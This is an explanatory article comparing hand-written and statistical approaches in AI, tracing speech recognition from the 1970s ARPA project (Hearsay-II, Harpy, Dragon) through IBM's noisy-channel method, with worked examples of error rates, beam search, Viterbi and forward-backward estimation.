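# Logic-based and statistical AI compared: speech recognition and other tasks

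## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether to write down facts and rules for a program to apply or to collect examples from which a program can estimate patterns. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe a field that favoured data in the 1950s, rules in the 1970s and data again from the 1990s. Speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into written words, is the case people cite most often. The other cases are translation, grammatical analysis, image recognition and reasoning.

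### Kinds of system

Suppose a naval officer tells a computer, "Send the two ships to Guam too." "Two", "to" and "too" sound alike when a speaker pronounces each with its full vowel, so a program that detects this sound between "the" and "ships" must use other information to choose the spelling.

A *symbolic system* manipulates explicit symbols, such as words, categories or logical statements, according to stated rules. A *logic-based system* is a symbolic system that deduces its answers from explicit statements. To identify the third word in "send the two ships", it might use these statements: the word is "two", "to" or "too"; it stands directly between "the" and "ships"; "ships" is a noun; and neither "to" nor "too" ever stands directly between "the" and a noun. If these statements are true, the word must be "two". But "the" is short and unstressed, so a microphone can easily miss it. If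 the program has only "send", the doubtful sound and "ships", its premises no longer rule out "to" or "too", and it cannot deduce which word was spoken.

In a *rule-based system* the behaviour comes mainly from rules that people wrote, whether or not the program uses formal deduction. For example, a program that chooses between "two", "to" and "too" might have three rules: before a plural noun, choose "two"; otherwise, before a place name, choose "to"; at the end of a sentence, choose "too". The program works down the list and applies the first rule that fits, without proving anything. The first rule gives the wrong word in "We wrote to sailors", and the last gives the wrong word in "Who did you write to?", so the programmer adds exceptions, and later exceptions to those. English has many exceptions, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) mentions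 an informal grammar of more than 1,700 pages that is still incomplete.

A *statistical system* scores possible answers with numbers that it estimates from data. The simplest kind uses counts. Suppose that in a collection of text, "two" appears between "the" and "ships" 198 times, "to" appears there twice because of typing errors, and "too" never does. The scores are then 0.99, 0.01 and zero. The program writes "two", but it can keep "to" as a remote possibility in case later words make it more likely. If "the" is missing, the program can still rank the three words, though less reliably, by using counts for "send" and "ships".

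A *neural network* is a statistical system made of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections from examples. The sound and the neighbouring words enter as lists of numbers. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the connection strengths, and passes on a result. The final output is three numbers, one for each spelling. During training, a procedure adjusts the strengths so that the correct spelling scores higher next time. Nobody specifies that the preceding word matters, and usually no single connection corresponds to a rule about nouns. A *hybrid system* combines learned parts with hand-written rules or formal deduction. For example, a network could score the spellings while a written rule bars "to" between "the" and a noun.

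### Three separate questions

The debate over rules and statistics mixes three separate questions. The first is whether people write the knowledge or a program learns it. The second is whether the system treats each piece of evidence as either true or false, or as a matter of degree. The third is whether the system deduces its answer or scores the candidates and picks the best.

The answers can be mixed, so written knowledge does not have to go with strict evidence and deduction, or learning with graded evidence and scoring. For example, a programmer could give "two" three points if "the" comes before it and two more if a plural noun follows, give "to" four points if a place name follows, and have the program add up the points. This program uses graded evidence and scoring, even though a person chose every number by judgement. A program can also learn strict if-then rules from examples.

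| Way of choosing the spelling | Source of the knowledge | Evidence | Route to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about grammar | People | All-or-nothing | Deduction |
| Written list of rules | People | All-or-nothing | First rule that fits |
| Written clues with points | People | Graded | Scoring |
| If-then rules from examples | Data | All-or-nothing | First rule that fits |
| Counts or a neural network | Data | Graded | Scoring |

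Working systems also combine the two approaches. In June 1988 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested the speech recognisers it was funding. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* required each laboratory to run its recogniser once with a "word-pair grammar", a list of which words could follow which, without probabilities. A recogniser such as Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx therefore scored sounds statistically while following a grammar that either allowed or ruled out each word pair. Halevy and colleagues call the choice between hand-coded grammars and statistics a false dichotomy, and on this evidence they are right.

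Most of the famous contests tested hand-written knowledge against learned knowledge. They did not test pure deduction. Even the hand-built speech systems of the 1971–1976 American project largely used scores to weigh their clues. When such a system lost, the result was evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but not much evidence about deduction.

### Training data and test data

A learned system needs *training data*, the examples from which it estimates its numbers. Its builders then measure it on separate *test data*, because a program that only stored the training sentences would score perfectly on them and fail on new ones. Hand-written systems also need test sentences that their programmers haven't read, since a programmer who has read them can write rules that fit only those sentences.

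Keeping training and test data separate takes care. The June 1988 test used 300 sentences, 25 from each of twelve speakers. Eight of those speakers also appeared in a pool of recordings for developing speaker-independent recognisers, which are meant to work for speakers absent from their training data. Pallett recounts that researchers noticed the overlap and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. In the October 1987 test, the organisers hoped to show progress on hard cases, so for each of four speakers they reused ten sentences on which the recogniser of one contractor, BBN, had already made mistakes. This lowered the average score and meant that BBN had already seen part of the test.

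### Counting errors

The standard measure in speech recognition is the *word error rate*. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. It counts substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word), and divides by the number of words in the transcript:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

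Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a real telephone call in *Automatic Speech Recognition*. The caller said "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night", which is 13 words. The recogniser produced "i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of stores last ...". The best alignment has six substitutions (including "love" for "left" and "stores" for "upstairs"), three insertions ("got", "it" and "form") and one deletion (the first "phone"). Ten errors over 13 words give a word error rate of 76.9 percent. The rate can pass 100 percent because insertions count as errors. For example, a recogniser that turns "yes" into "the guest" makes two errors on one word, a rate of 200 percent.

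*Sentence error*, a stricter measure, is the share of sentences with at least one wrong, missing or extra word. *Semantic error* counts a sentence as wrong only if the system's interpretation would lead to the wrong action or answer. If one recogniser drops "the" from the officer's seven-word order and another writes "ten" for "two", each has a word error rate of one in seven, about 14 percent, and each has got the sentence wrong. Only the second has made a semantic error, since it would send the wrong number of ships. The American project of the 1970s set its target in semantic error, whereas later tests mostly reported word error, so figures from the two periods are not directly comparable.

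The 1988 scoring rules show how much judgement goes into counting errors. Missing instances of "the" made up a large share of good recognisers' errors, and Pallett let laboratories report sentences with this error separately as "semantically OK", though they still counted as errors. If a recogniser ran without a grammar, the scorer forgave homophone errors such as "to" for "two", because the words sound the same. If it ran with a grammar, these errors counted, because the recogniser should have been able to use the surrounding words to choose the right one.

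The alignment also has a bias that makes bad recognisers look somewhat better than they are. The scorer chooses the alignment with the lowest total penalty, and one substitution carries a smaller penalty than an insertion plus a deletion. The researcher Melvyn Hunt measured the effect by simulation. It was negligible for an accurate recogniser, where the scorer reported an insertion rate of 2.46 percent and the true rate was 2.54 percent. For a very poor one, the scorer reported 73.2 percent insertions and 0.16 percent deletions, when the true rates were 100 and 26.9 percent.

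### Pierce's letter and the turn to shared tests

Few of these conventions existed in 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. Furui (古井, 2015) summarises the letter in an article with the same title. Pierce held that people take in rather little of what reaches their ears and supply the rest from memory. For example, native English speakers can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a general speech recogniser would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker, and he saw no prospect of one. He also thought the research took a great deal of money and time and produced no sure knowledge, and he called it "an experience, not an experiment". Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition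 for several years, until Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it.

Pierce's premise about hearing has held up, as the three homophones illustrate, but his inference that a recogniser needs a native speaker's intelligence looks weaker. Jurafsky and Martin report that by about 2023 recognisers got only 1.4 percent of words wrong on clearly recorded audiobooks. Statistics on which words follow which turned out to be enough for a good part of the guessing that Pierce described. A machine that takes orders about ships also faces a much smaller problem than a passenger on a train does, because few sentences make sense as orders.

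The complaint about method lasted longer. Church and Hestness recall that in the boom years of the 1970s, researchers would declare the problems in their last proposal solved and ask for money to attack harder ones. Before Church wrote an early paper on labelling words by part of speech, published in 1988, he heard that this problem and all of syntax had been solved. By then the boom had ended. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted funding in the mid-1980s by making measurement central to the programme. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that the programmes "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

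The National Bureau of Standards, later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests and did not enter a system of its own. It sent laboratories recordings for development and testing, and they ran their systems on them and returned the results. According to *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, the recordings first went out on magnetic tapes, which were often unreadable, and later on compact discs. The tests took place roughly once a year. Jurafsky and Martin think they also changed the field, because laboratories could see which ideas had cut errors the year before and copied them. The statistical methods that came to dominate speech recognition probably spread faster as a result.

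### What a shared test can settle

A shared test can show which of two complete systems makes fewer errors on a given body of material, but the difference may be due to chance. The usual check is to divide the recordings into short segments, subtract one system's errors from the other's in each segment, and test whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. Published rankings often omit such checks, and Church and Hestness note that these rankings rarely include error bars.

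Establishing why one system won is much harder. Rival entries differ in their training data, computing power and builders' skill, as well as in their approach to knowledge. The 1988 rules isolated one cause by requiring each laboratory to run its recogniser with and without the word-pair grammar and change nothing else. The difference between the two runs measured the grammar's contribution. Comparisons between laboratories have no such control, but they are the ones people mostly quote in the dispute over rules and statistics.

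Results also transfer poorly from one kind of material to another. Jurafsky and Martin's table lists error rates of 1.4 percent for audiobooks, 5.8 percent for telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5 percent for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Jack Godfrey, who helped collect those telephone conversations, observed a large gap between scores in academic contests and performance on the tasks sponsors cared about.

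The human answer key is another source of doubt. People who label parts of speech agree with one another about as often as programs match their labels, and on the telephone conversations several companies have reported error rates within the range of human disagreement. Church and Hestness decline to conclude that the machines are as good as people. When two annotators disagree, both answers may be reasonable, but programs also make mistakes no person would make, and the score counts both kinds of mismatch equally. Answer keys can also be too strict. In one image-labelling collection, a program that answers "hat" is marked wrong if the key has "cap", so its score of about 50 percent probably understates its ability.

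Pierce had complained that speech research yielded no sure knowledge. Shared tests partly answered that complaint, since funders could now see whether errors were falling. But Church and Hestness find that reviewers now grade papers more on numbers than on insight, and a lower error rate does not by itself show which part of a method caused it.

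## Speech recognition from hand-written knowledge, 1971-1976

Two years after Pierce's letter, ARPA, as DARPA was then called, began a five-year project to build machines that could act on spoken sentences. A study committee set numerical targets in 1971, and *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reprints them. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech, sentences spoken without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone. It should handle about 1,000 words, make semantic errors in fewer than 10 percent of sentences, and answer within a few times the length of the utterance on a machine that executes 100 million instructions per second. The committee gave the plan only "a moderate chance of success". Raj Reddy, who supervised the work at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls in *Multi-System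 Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977) that almost nobody had experience with connected speech at the outset.

The committee also made the problem easier in two ways. First, it allowed a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task, so the grammar would rule out nearly all of the 1,000 words at most points in a sentence. Second, it counted only semantic errors. For example, in late 1976 Hearsay-II, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of its test sentences but produced a wrong database query in only 9 percent.

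The groups that built complete systems all tried to combine several kinds of expert knowledge, because no single kind was reliable. Each uncertain sound also multiplied the number of possible phrases. In an example from Erman and colleagues, uncertainty about one vowel and one consonant leaves four possibilities: "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings".

### One question through Hearsay-II

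Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence. Its designers divided the work among about ten *knowledge sources*, program modules that each hold one kind of expertise, such as phonetics or grammar. In *Hearsay-II*, Erman and Lesser (1978) explain that the modules communicate through a shared store, the *blackboard*, instead of calling one another directly. The blackboard has separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry is a hypothesis with a credibility rating. One hypothesis might be that the word "today" runs from 100 to 600 milliseconds into the recording. A new hypothesis can trigger any module whose conditions it meets. More than 200 tasks were often waiting at once, so a scheduler estimated how useful each would be and ran the most promising one.

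Erman and colleagues trace one question through the system. A user who has already retrieved a list of articles asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The recording lasts 2.25 seconds. One module cuts it into short segments and compares each with 98 stored sound templates. Another proposes likely syllables, and a third looks these up in a pronunciation dictionary of 1,011 words. This produces 90 candidate words, each rated from 0 to 100. Only four are correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". "Any" and "Feigenbaum" are missing.

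The next module looks for candidates that could be adjacent, using a table of all ordered word pairs, of which the grammar allows 1.7 percent. It produces four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), and two wrong ones, "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

Hearsay-II now begins to use the grammar to supply words that the first pass missed. The grammar permits 292 words after an opening "are", and a check against the sound eliminates 277 of them. Of the rest, "Reddy" has the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", has only 65. A program that accepted only the top-rated word here would have failed. Hearsay-II instead turns to the other end of the sentence, where the grammar permits 100 words before "and Feldman". The sound check leaves 24, and "Feigenbaum" has the highest rating, 80. The program makes no progress with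 "eight" and drops it.

"Feigenbaum and Feldman" is long and well rated, so the scheduler keeps extending it backwards, first with "by" and then with "any". Since "any" is also the last word of the fragment "are any", the program joins the two fragments into a complete sentence rated 85. It discards several dozen rivals that could no longer beat this score, then works on others, including "are Reddy cited by". When none of them improves, it accepts the sentence. A last module turns the words into an instruction to narrow the list by author.

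The group tested whether it helped to start from reliable fragments anywhere in an utterance, changing only the search. The program got 33 percent of utterances wrong when it could do this, and 53 percent when it had to start at the beginning and work from left to right. In a separate experiment, removing the scheduler's priorities raised the error rate from 29 to 48 percent and more than doubled the processing time.

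Hearsay-II used very little deduction. Its grammar gave yes-or-no answers, but it decided everything else by ratings, some of which came from data. A training program had estimated the probabilities in the syllable rules from hand-labelled recordings, and the sound templates also came from labelled recordings. Hearsay-II was rule-based in the sense that people had written its dictionary, its grammar and the procedures in its modules.

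### Harpy's single network

Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built Harpy for the same document-retrieval task. It used the same sound segmentation and grammar as Hearsay-II. A separate program, the compiler, combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules about word boundaries in advance into one large network. Harpy used this network instead of Hearsay-II's modules, which exchanged information during recognition.

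Erman and colleagues illustrate the method with a six-sentence grammar. "Please help" can be followed by "me" or "us", and "Please show" by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The compiler first turns this grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish is a legal sentence. It then replaces each word with a small network of its possible pronunciations. Finally, it adjusts the joins between words, because neighbouring words affect each other's sounds. The two "s" sounds in "us something", for example, tend to run together. For the full 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for one speech sound at one place in the grammar, and took 13 hours to compile.

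To recognise an utterance, Harpy searches for the route through the network that best matches the recorded segments. Each mismatch between a segment and a node adds to a route's penalty, and Harpy keeps every route whose penalty is within a fixed margin of the lowest. Suppose the margin is 10 and someone says "please show us something". Partway into the second word, the route through "show" might have a penalty of 30 and the route through "help" a penalty of 36, so Harpy keeps both. A few segments later the penalties are 41 and 60, and Harpy drops "help". At the start of the third word, the route through "me" might have a penalty of 52 and the route through "us" a penalty of 55. Harpy again keeps both, so later sounds can still put "us" ahead. When the recording ends, Harpy outputs the sentence given by the complete route with the lowest penalty.

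This procedure is called *beam search*, and the margin is the width of the beam. Its advantage over keeping a fixed number of routes is that the effort varies with the difficulty. Harpy keeps many routes when unclear sounds give them similar scores, and few when one route is plainly better. Typically it had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes. It never goes back, so if the correct route falls outside the beam even once, Harpy cannot recognize the sentence correctly. Lowerre chose the width by trial and error on test runs.

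The drawback of this design was its rigidity. Every kind of knowledge had to take the form of a network, and the network grew quickly with the language. Erman and colleagues doubted that the design could incorporate more complex knowledge, although they conceded that cheaper memory would help with the network's size.

### HWIM and the SDC system

Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company, built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", to answer questions about travel planning. Like Hearsay-II, it found candidate words in the sound and extended the most promising fragments, but a central control program called the other modules directly. HWIM also treated evidence more formally than Hearsay-II. Its designers measured how reliable each module's ratings had been on sample data and combined the ratings using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.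 One of its search strategies also guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found would have the highest rating of any it could find, though that sentence could still be wrong if the ratings were inaccurate.

Once the words had been recognized, HWIM came closer to logical reasoning than the other systems did. A BBN progress report, *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976), lists a component for "inferential fact retrieval and question answering" alongside the acoustic and grammatical ones.

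The System Development Corporation (SDC) worked on spoken queries to a database. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) describes an early version in which a parser predicted phrases from the grammar, the theme of the conversation and a simple model of the user. Other modules then compared the predicted words and syllables with the sound. A fourth group, at the Stanford Research Institute, never connected its language components to a working recogniser for a large vocabulary. It tested them with a simulated one, so its system is not in the final results.

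### The final results

Erman and colleagues reproduce the figures from September 1976. The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next, and the last column gives millions of computer instructions per second of speech. The target was about 300 million instructions per second of speech.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing cost |
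|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy made half the permitted errors and used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. Hearsay-II had an error rate under 10 percent with the simpler of its two grammars, but with only one speaker. The other two systems missed the error target by a wide margin.

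They also had harder tasks. HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's did, and Hearsay-II's error rate rose from 9 to 26 percent when its branching factor went from 33 to 46. The table therefore doesn't show that HWIM's method was worse than Harpy's. Dividing by the branching factor would not correct for the difference, because the branching factor is an average and doesn't show where the choices fall. In one experiment Hearsay-II made 11.8 percent semantic errors on a language with about 36 possible next words in the test sentences, and 20.6 percent on another with about 27. In the first language most of the choice was concentrated at a few points, such as after "about" or "on". Nobody ran the four systems on a common test, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task.

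Only Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a task. Harpy's figure comes from 184 sentences by five speakers and Hearsay-II's from 22 by one, so the tests had at most those 22 sentences in common, although Erman and colleagues state that the two systems had "the same test data". Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, dates from April 1976, five months before the final tests, so it cannot show which sentences the two systems shared in September.

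The small number of test sentences matters more than the overlap. Nine percent of 22 sentences is two, and a system with a true error rate of 5 percent would get at least two wrong in a test of that length about 30 percent of the time, so the gap between 5 and 9 percent could easily be luck. But by Reddy's figures, Hearsay-II had a 16 percent semantic error rate on about 100 of its training utterances, even with the simpler grammar, so the official 9 percent probably understates its error rate. Harpy's lead is therefore likely to be real, but the evidence for it comes more from the larger set of training utterances and from speed than from the 5 and 9 percent figures.

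Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, give three reasons for Harpy's lead. First, Harpy was efficient enough to examine more of the possible sentences, and it could keep considering a candidate after several sounds matched badly, where Hearsay-II had to give up early. Second, Harpy had better rules for how sounds change where words meet. They call this an accident of the two systems' histories, because Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Third, Harpy's builders had debugged and tuned it far more, because they had settled its structure early and each test run took little computer time. The first full version of Hearsay-II, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words, and in August the group assembled the version it finally tested.

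Two of these reasons concern how well people had written and tested their rules, and the third concerns search, so none of them is about statistics versus hand-written rules. The late rush is, however, some evidence of how much work a system of many expert modules takes. The Carnegie Mellon group wrote about 40 knowledge sources over three years, and each took one or two people between two months and three years.

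### Dragon, the statistical system

Harpy's network had a predecessor in Dragon, a recogniser that James Baker, another Carnegie Mellon student, first demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon treated speech as a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states follow one another and produce observable sounds with set probabilities. Baker put pronunciation and grammar into a single network of such states. The program considered every route through the network and chose the most probable.

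Lowerre compared Dragon with Hearsay-I, the 1972 forerunner of Hearsay-II. Hearsay-I had modules for sound, grammar and meaning that proposed words and checked one another's proposals. Both systems processed the same 102 utterances (578 words) by one speaker and started from the same acoustic measurements. Baker's thesis gives the results for five tasks. One of them, "formant", consists of commands to a speech-analysis program.

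| Task | Vocabulary | Sentences right: Hearsay-I | Sentences right: Dragon | Words right: Hearsay-I | Words right: Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 24 | 32% | 68% | 69% | 94% |
| Doctor | 66 | 24% | 76% | 49% | 88% |
| Desk calculator | 37 | 22% | 17% | 53% | 63% |
| News | 28 | 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Formant | 194 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 84% |
| All | | 31% | 49% | 55% | 83% |

Reddy expresses the same totals as average sentence error rates of 69 percent for Hearsay-I and 51 percent for Dragon. (His paper lists 162 utterances for Hearsay-I, but the count of 578 words shows that he means this test.) Dragon identified more words than Hearsay-I on every task. It recognized more whole sentences on two tasks, the same number on two and slightly fewer on one.

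Some of Dragon's large advantage over Hearsay-I came from the conditions of the test. Dragon had no component for meaning, so Lowerre switched off the one in Hearsay-I, which in chess could use the position on the board to reject senseless moves. Baker had developed Dragon on sentences from chess, doctor and formant, while the Hearsay-I group had worked on every task except formant. This difference probably explains part of the very large gap in word recognition on the formant task, and it may have held Dragon back on the desk calculator. On chess and doctor, which both sides had prepared for, Dragon got 31 of 43 sentences right and Hearsay-I got 12. But Reddy says that Hearsay-I could reach a sentence error of 21 percent on chess after careful training, which is better than Dragon's 32 percent in Lowerre's test.

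Dragon had the mathematical form of a statistical system, but Baker had estimated few of its numbers from data. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next were default values, with 0.9 for staying in the same sound for another hundredth of a second and equal shares for the alternatives that the grammar allowed. Baker picked the initial sound prototypes by hand from 50 training sentences, and converted the distance between a sound and a prototype into a probability with a formula he called arbitrary in his thesis. People had also written the grammar and the dictionary. Dragon differed from Hearsay-I mainly in putting its knowledge into one network and delaying every decision until the end of the sentence.

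The delay required a lot of computation. Reddy says Dragon was roughly 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I, although Baker's timings give a ratio of only 3.5 on chess. Because Dragon examined every state at every moment, its running time grew with the size of the network. For a network of 15,000 states, Baker's formula gives a running time of about 1,000 times the length of the utterance, or more than half an hour for the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman.

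Lowerre designed Harpy after studying which design choices had helped or hurt these two systems. According to the thesis, Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities. Two nodes were either connected or not, and only the match with the sound contributed to the score. Dropping the probabilities can have lost little information, because Dragon had used default values for them. Harpy used beam search instead of examining every route, and it worked on whole sound segments instead of hundredths of a second. It relied on data more than Dragon in one respect, because Lowerre added semi-automatic methods for learning pronunciations and sound templates from recordings. Harpy was a hybrid by the definitions used here, because people wrote its grammar and word-boundary rules, while its sound templates came partly from training.

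### Who won

Later writers disagree about the outcome. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) writes that newer methods based on hidden Markov models, which "did much more computation", beat methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. He uses the contest as an example of his argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat built-in human knowledge. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* names Harpy as the winner. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the recognisers and Harpy the best of the rest.

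The documents from the time favour the museum's account. Harpy came first in the final results, and Reddy called it the most successful connected-speech system up to then. Dragon does not appear in those results. Its published scores come from vocabularies of at most 194 words, about a fifth of what the project required, and its 51 percent error rate on those tasks would not have met the target.

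Jelinek's view deserves some weight, because he attended the project's meetings and led the IBM speech group that later hired Baker. He may have meant that Dragon had the best idea, and if so, the next two decades supported him. But his account is weak evidence about the results. He gives no scores and remembers the project as lasting six years, when the documents show five. He also illustrates its task with questions about ships from a "Resource Management" grammar, whereas Harpy and Hearsay-II retrieved documents and HWIM planned travel. He is more reliable about his own laboratory, and he writes that IBM was invited to the meetings "but we did not compete". Erman and colleagues likewise treat IBM's research as separate work with a different aim. IBM's statistical recogniser therefore cannot be the winner Sutton has in mind.

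The evidence supports a weaker version of Sutton's claim. Dragon, an early statistical system, beat the knowledge-based Hearsay-I in Lowerre's matched test, and Harpy, the eventual winner, took its network from Dragon. But Harpy had discarded the transition probabilities, and it used the same hand-written grammar as its closest rival. Sutton's point about computation has less support. Dragon used more computation than Hearsay-I, but Harpy used the least of the four finalists, a third as much as Hearsay-II and about an eighteenth as much as HWIM. Harpy could search more widely than Hearsay-II because each step took so little computation.

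## Speech recognition as a statistical problem

IBM set up a speech group in early 1972, the year after ARPA began its project. Jelinek, who took charge that summer, recalls that the company feared customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and that someone proposed speech recognition as a way to use more of it. Only four members of the group knew anything about speech. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and they treated a person speaking to a computer as another such channel.

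### Choosing the most probable sentence

The speaker has a string of words, W, in mind. The speaker's voice, the microphone and the first stage of processing turn W into a string of acoustic measurements, A. The same words never produce quite the same measurements twice. The recogniser receives only A and must find the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the measurements.

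Nobody can estimate this probability by counting, because a given A practically never recurs. Bayes' theorem replaces it with quantities that are easier to estimate:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so it can't affect which one wins, and the recogniser can ignore it:

best W = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

This is the *noisy-channel formula*. One part of the program, the *acoustic model*, estimates P(A | W), the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. Another part, the *language model*, estimates P(W), the probability that anyone would say W. Both names originated at IBM.

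Suppose the naval officer says "send two ships" over a poor line, and two candidates are left. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "send two ships" | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0000008 |
| "send two chips" | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.00000003 |

The sound fits "chips" slightly better, but "ships" is far more common in naval orders, and its product is about 27 times as large. Clearer evidence from the sound could reverse the result. If the acoustic scores were 0.0001 for "ships" and 0.006 for "chips", the products would be 0.00000004 and 0.00000006, and "chips" would be chosen. "Two", "to" and "too" sound the same, so their acoustic scores are equal and the choice depends only on the language model.

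Hearsay-II also weighed sound against grammar, but its ratings from 0 to 100 had no fixed meaning. Its designers therefore had to judge how much a good rating from one module should count against a poor one from another, whereas probabilities can simply be multiplied. The formula also splits the work in two, since the acoustic model needs recordings and the language model needs only text, which is much cheaper to collect. The probabilities need not be learned from data, however. In IBM's first experiments, P(W) came from a hand-written grammar.

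### Hidden Markov models

To compute P(A | W), IBM first simplified the sound. A program measured it 100 times a second and replaced each measurement with the label of the closest of 200 reference sounds, so A became a string of labels. In IBM's later dictation system, this step cut the data from 30,000 bytes a second to 100, according to Averbuch (1987).

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes how a word might generate such a string. At each step, the model is in one of several states and emits one label, drawn at random according to that state's *output probabilities*. It then stays in that state or moves to another, according to the *transition probabilities*. The states are hidden because any state could have emitted a given label, so the labels do not reveal the sequence of states. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the 1990s, describes a typical design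 in which each speech sound, or *phone*, has a small model with three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. A state can repeat, which allows for slow speech, and the model can skip the middle state when the sound is very short. The program joins phone models into words using a pronunciation dictionary, and joins words into sentences.

A toy model of the word "two" needs only a state for "t" and a state for "oo", with two possible labels, "hiss" and "hum":

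| State | Emits hiss | Emits hum | Stays | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "t" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "oo" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The recording has four intervals: hiss, hiss, hum, hum. The word must start in "t" and end in "oo". The program finds the most probable route with the *Viterbi algorithm*, which keeps only the best route into each state at each interval.

In the first interval the model must be in "t", and the probability of a hiss is 0.8. In the second interval it can stay in "t", which gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, or move to "oo", which gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032. In the third interval two routes lead to "oo". The route from "t" has probability 0.384 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.138, and the route that was already in "oo" has probability 0.032 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.020. The program keeps the route from "t" because it is more probable, and discards the other.

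| Interval | Label | Best route ending in "t" | Best route ending in "oo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hiss | 0.8 | none |
| 2 | hiss | 0.384 | 0.032 |
| 3 | hum | 0.046 | 0.138 |
| 4 | hum | 0.006 | 0.087 |

The winning route has probability 0.087 and runs "t", "t", "oo", "oo". (Every route must finally leave "oo", with probability 0.3, so this factor makes no difference.)

The Viterbi algorithm can safely discard the less probable of two routes to the same state because what the model does next depends only on its current state. Two routes that have reached "oo" have the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities, so the less probable route can never overtake the other. If any of three states could follow any other, one second of speech would have 3^100 possible routes, about 5 followed by 47 zeros. Because the algorithm discards routes as it goes, its work grows only in proportion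 to the number of states and the length of the recording.

The Viterbi algorithm still only approximates P(A | W), which is the total probability of all the routes through a sentence, because it counts only the most probable route. If one sentence has two routes with probability 0.03 each and another has a single route with probability 0.04, Viterbi picks the second, although the first has a higher total of 0.06. Jelinek's group knew this and used the algorithm anyway. Later recognisers also used beam search, taken from Harpy.

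### Learning the numbers from recordings

Dragon, the Carnegie Mellon recogniser of 1974, had the same mathematical form, but Baker had set most of its probabilities by hand. The alternative was to estimate them with the *forward-backward algorithm*, which Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses had developed in the late 1960s. The algorithm requires recordings, a transcript of the words, a pronunciation dictionary and a rough first guess at the probabilities.

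Nobody has marked which state produced which label, so the algorithm counts in fractions. Of the three routes through the toy recording, the best has probability 0.087, the one that stays in "t" for three intervals has 0.017, and the one that leaves "t" after a single interval has 0.013. These are about 75, 14 and 11 percent of the total. The third interval was therefore "t" with probability 0.14 and "oo" with probability 0.86, and the algorithm counts it toward each state in those proportions.

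Over the whole recording, the shares for "t" add up to 2.03 intervals, of which 1.89 were hisses. The new estimate of the probability that "t" emits a hiss is therefore 1.89 / 2.03 = 0.93, up from 0.8. In the same way, the probability of staying in "t" falls from 0.6 to 0.51. The program then repeats the calculation with the new numbers. A real recording has too many routes to list, so the algorithm makes one pass forward, adding up the probabilities of all the routes to each state at each interval, and one pass backward, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to finish from there. Each state's share of an interval is proportional to the product of these two totals.

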